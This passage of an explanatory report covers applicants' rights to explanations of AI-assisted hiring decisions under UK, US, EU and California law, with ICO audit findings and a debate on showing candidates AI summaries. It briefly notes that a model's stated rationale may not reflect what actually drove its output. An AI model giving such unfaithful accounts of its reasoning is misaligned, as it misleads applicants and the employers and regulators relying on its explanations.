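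Britain has kept similar rights to access and correction. Since February 2026 it has allowed more kinds of automated decision than the EU does, but people can still obtain information about a significant decision, contest it and ask for human intervention. The ICO audited providers of AI recruitment tools in 2024 and made nearly 300 recommendations. Some tools inferred applicants' gender or ethnicity from details such as names, and the ICO found these inferences too inaccurate even for monitoring bias. Some let recruiters filter out people with certain protected characteristics, and some kept candidates' data indefinitely. These findings concern privacy and fairness and do not measure how often the tools' summaries were wrong.

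### Explanations that need not be faithful

Most of these laws require less than a faithful rationale.

| Law | What the applicant can learn | Must the explanation be faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| FCRA | That a report contributed to the rejection, and who supplied it | No; the notice need not give reasons |
| California privacy rules, from 2027 | The system's logic, and how the business used its output | Not expressly |
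| GDPR, after C-203/22 | The procedure and principles actually applied | Probably, but only for automated decisions under Article 22 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Not expressly |

Article 86 is broader than the GDPR right in that it can apply when a person makes the final decision. But its text sets no test for whether the stated elements influenced the decision, so an employer could paste in the model's own rationale and appear to comply. A court might find that an unfaithful explanation isn't "clear and meaningful", as the article requires. The applicant would need evidence that it was unfaithful, though, and usually only the employer or vendor can get that evidence.

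C-203/22 suggests a better kind of explanation. The model's own rationale mentioned only supervision, but the hospital could use the results of the invented test on the nurse's résumé to explain that a day-shift post would have helped far more than two extra years of supervision.

### Whether candidates should see the text

The argument for showing candidates the text is that they know their own careers and can spot some errors in seconds. The nurse would notice the missing care-home post at once, while a reviewer would have to search the interview for it. Kistler argues from fairness, and the National Law Review article quotes her as saying, "I think I deserve to know what's being collected about me". The FCRA already gives people a chance to see their background checks, for the same reason. The complaint quotes a Senate report, which argued that someone who doesn't know he lost a job because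 of a report can't "tell his side of the story".

Employers have reasons to object to showing candidates these summaries and rationales. A summary may reveal what a referee wrote in confidence, and British law exempts confidential references from access requests. Candidates who see their scores and rationales may learn which phrases raise their scores and rewrite their résumés to match. Some will dispute judgements they dislike rather than factual errors. Vendors may fear exposing trade secrets or evidence for a lawsuit.

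Most of these objections apply more to scores, rationales and references than to a list of facts from the candidate's own résumé and interview. An employer could show each candidate that list before deciding and give everyone the same few days to correct it. If 20 of 200 candidates replied and each reply took six minutes to check, checking them would take two hours, compared with 20 hours to read every file. But candidates with more time or confidence may be more likely to reply, so the employer would still need to check a sample of files from those who don't.

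Candidates also have little reason to report errors that help them. The nurse would probably point out the care-home post, but might say nothing about the team of twelve.
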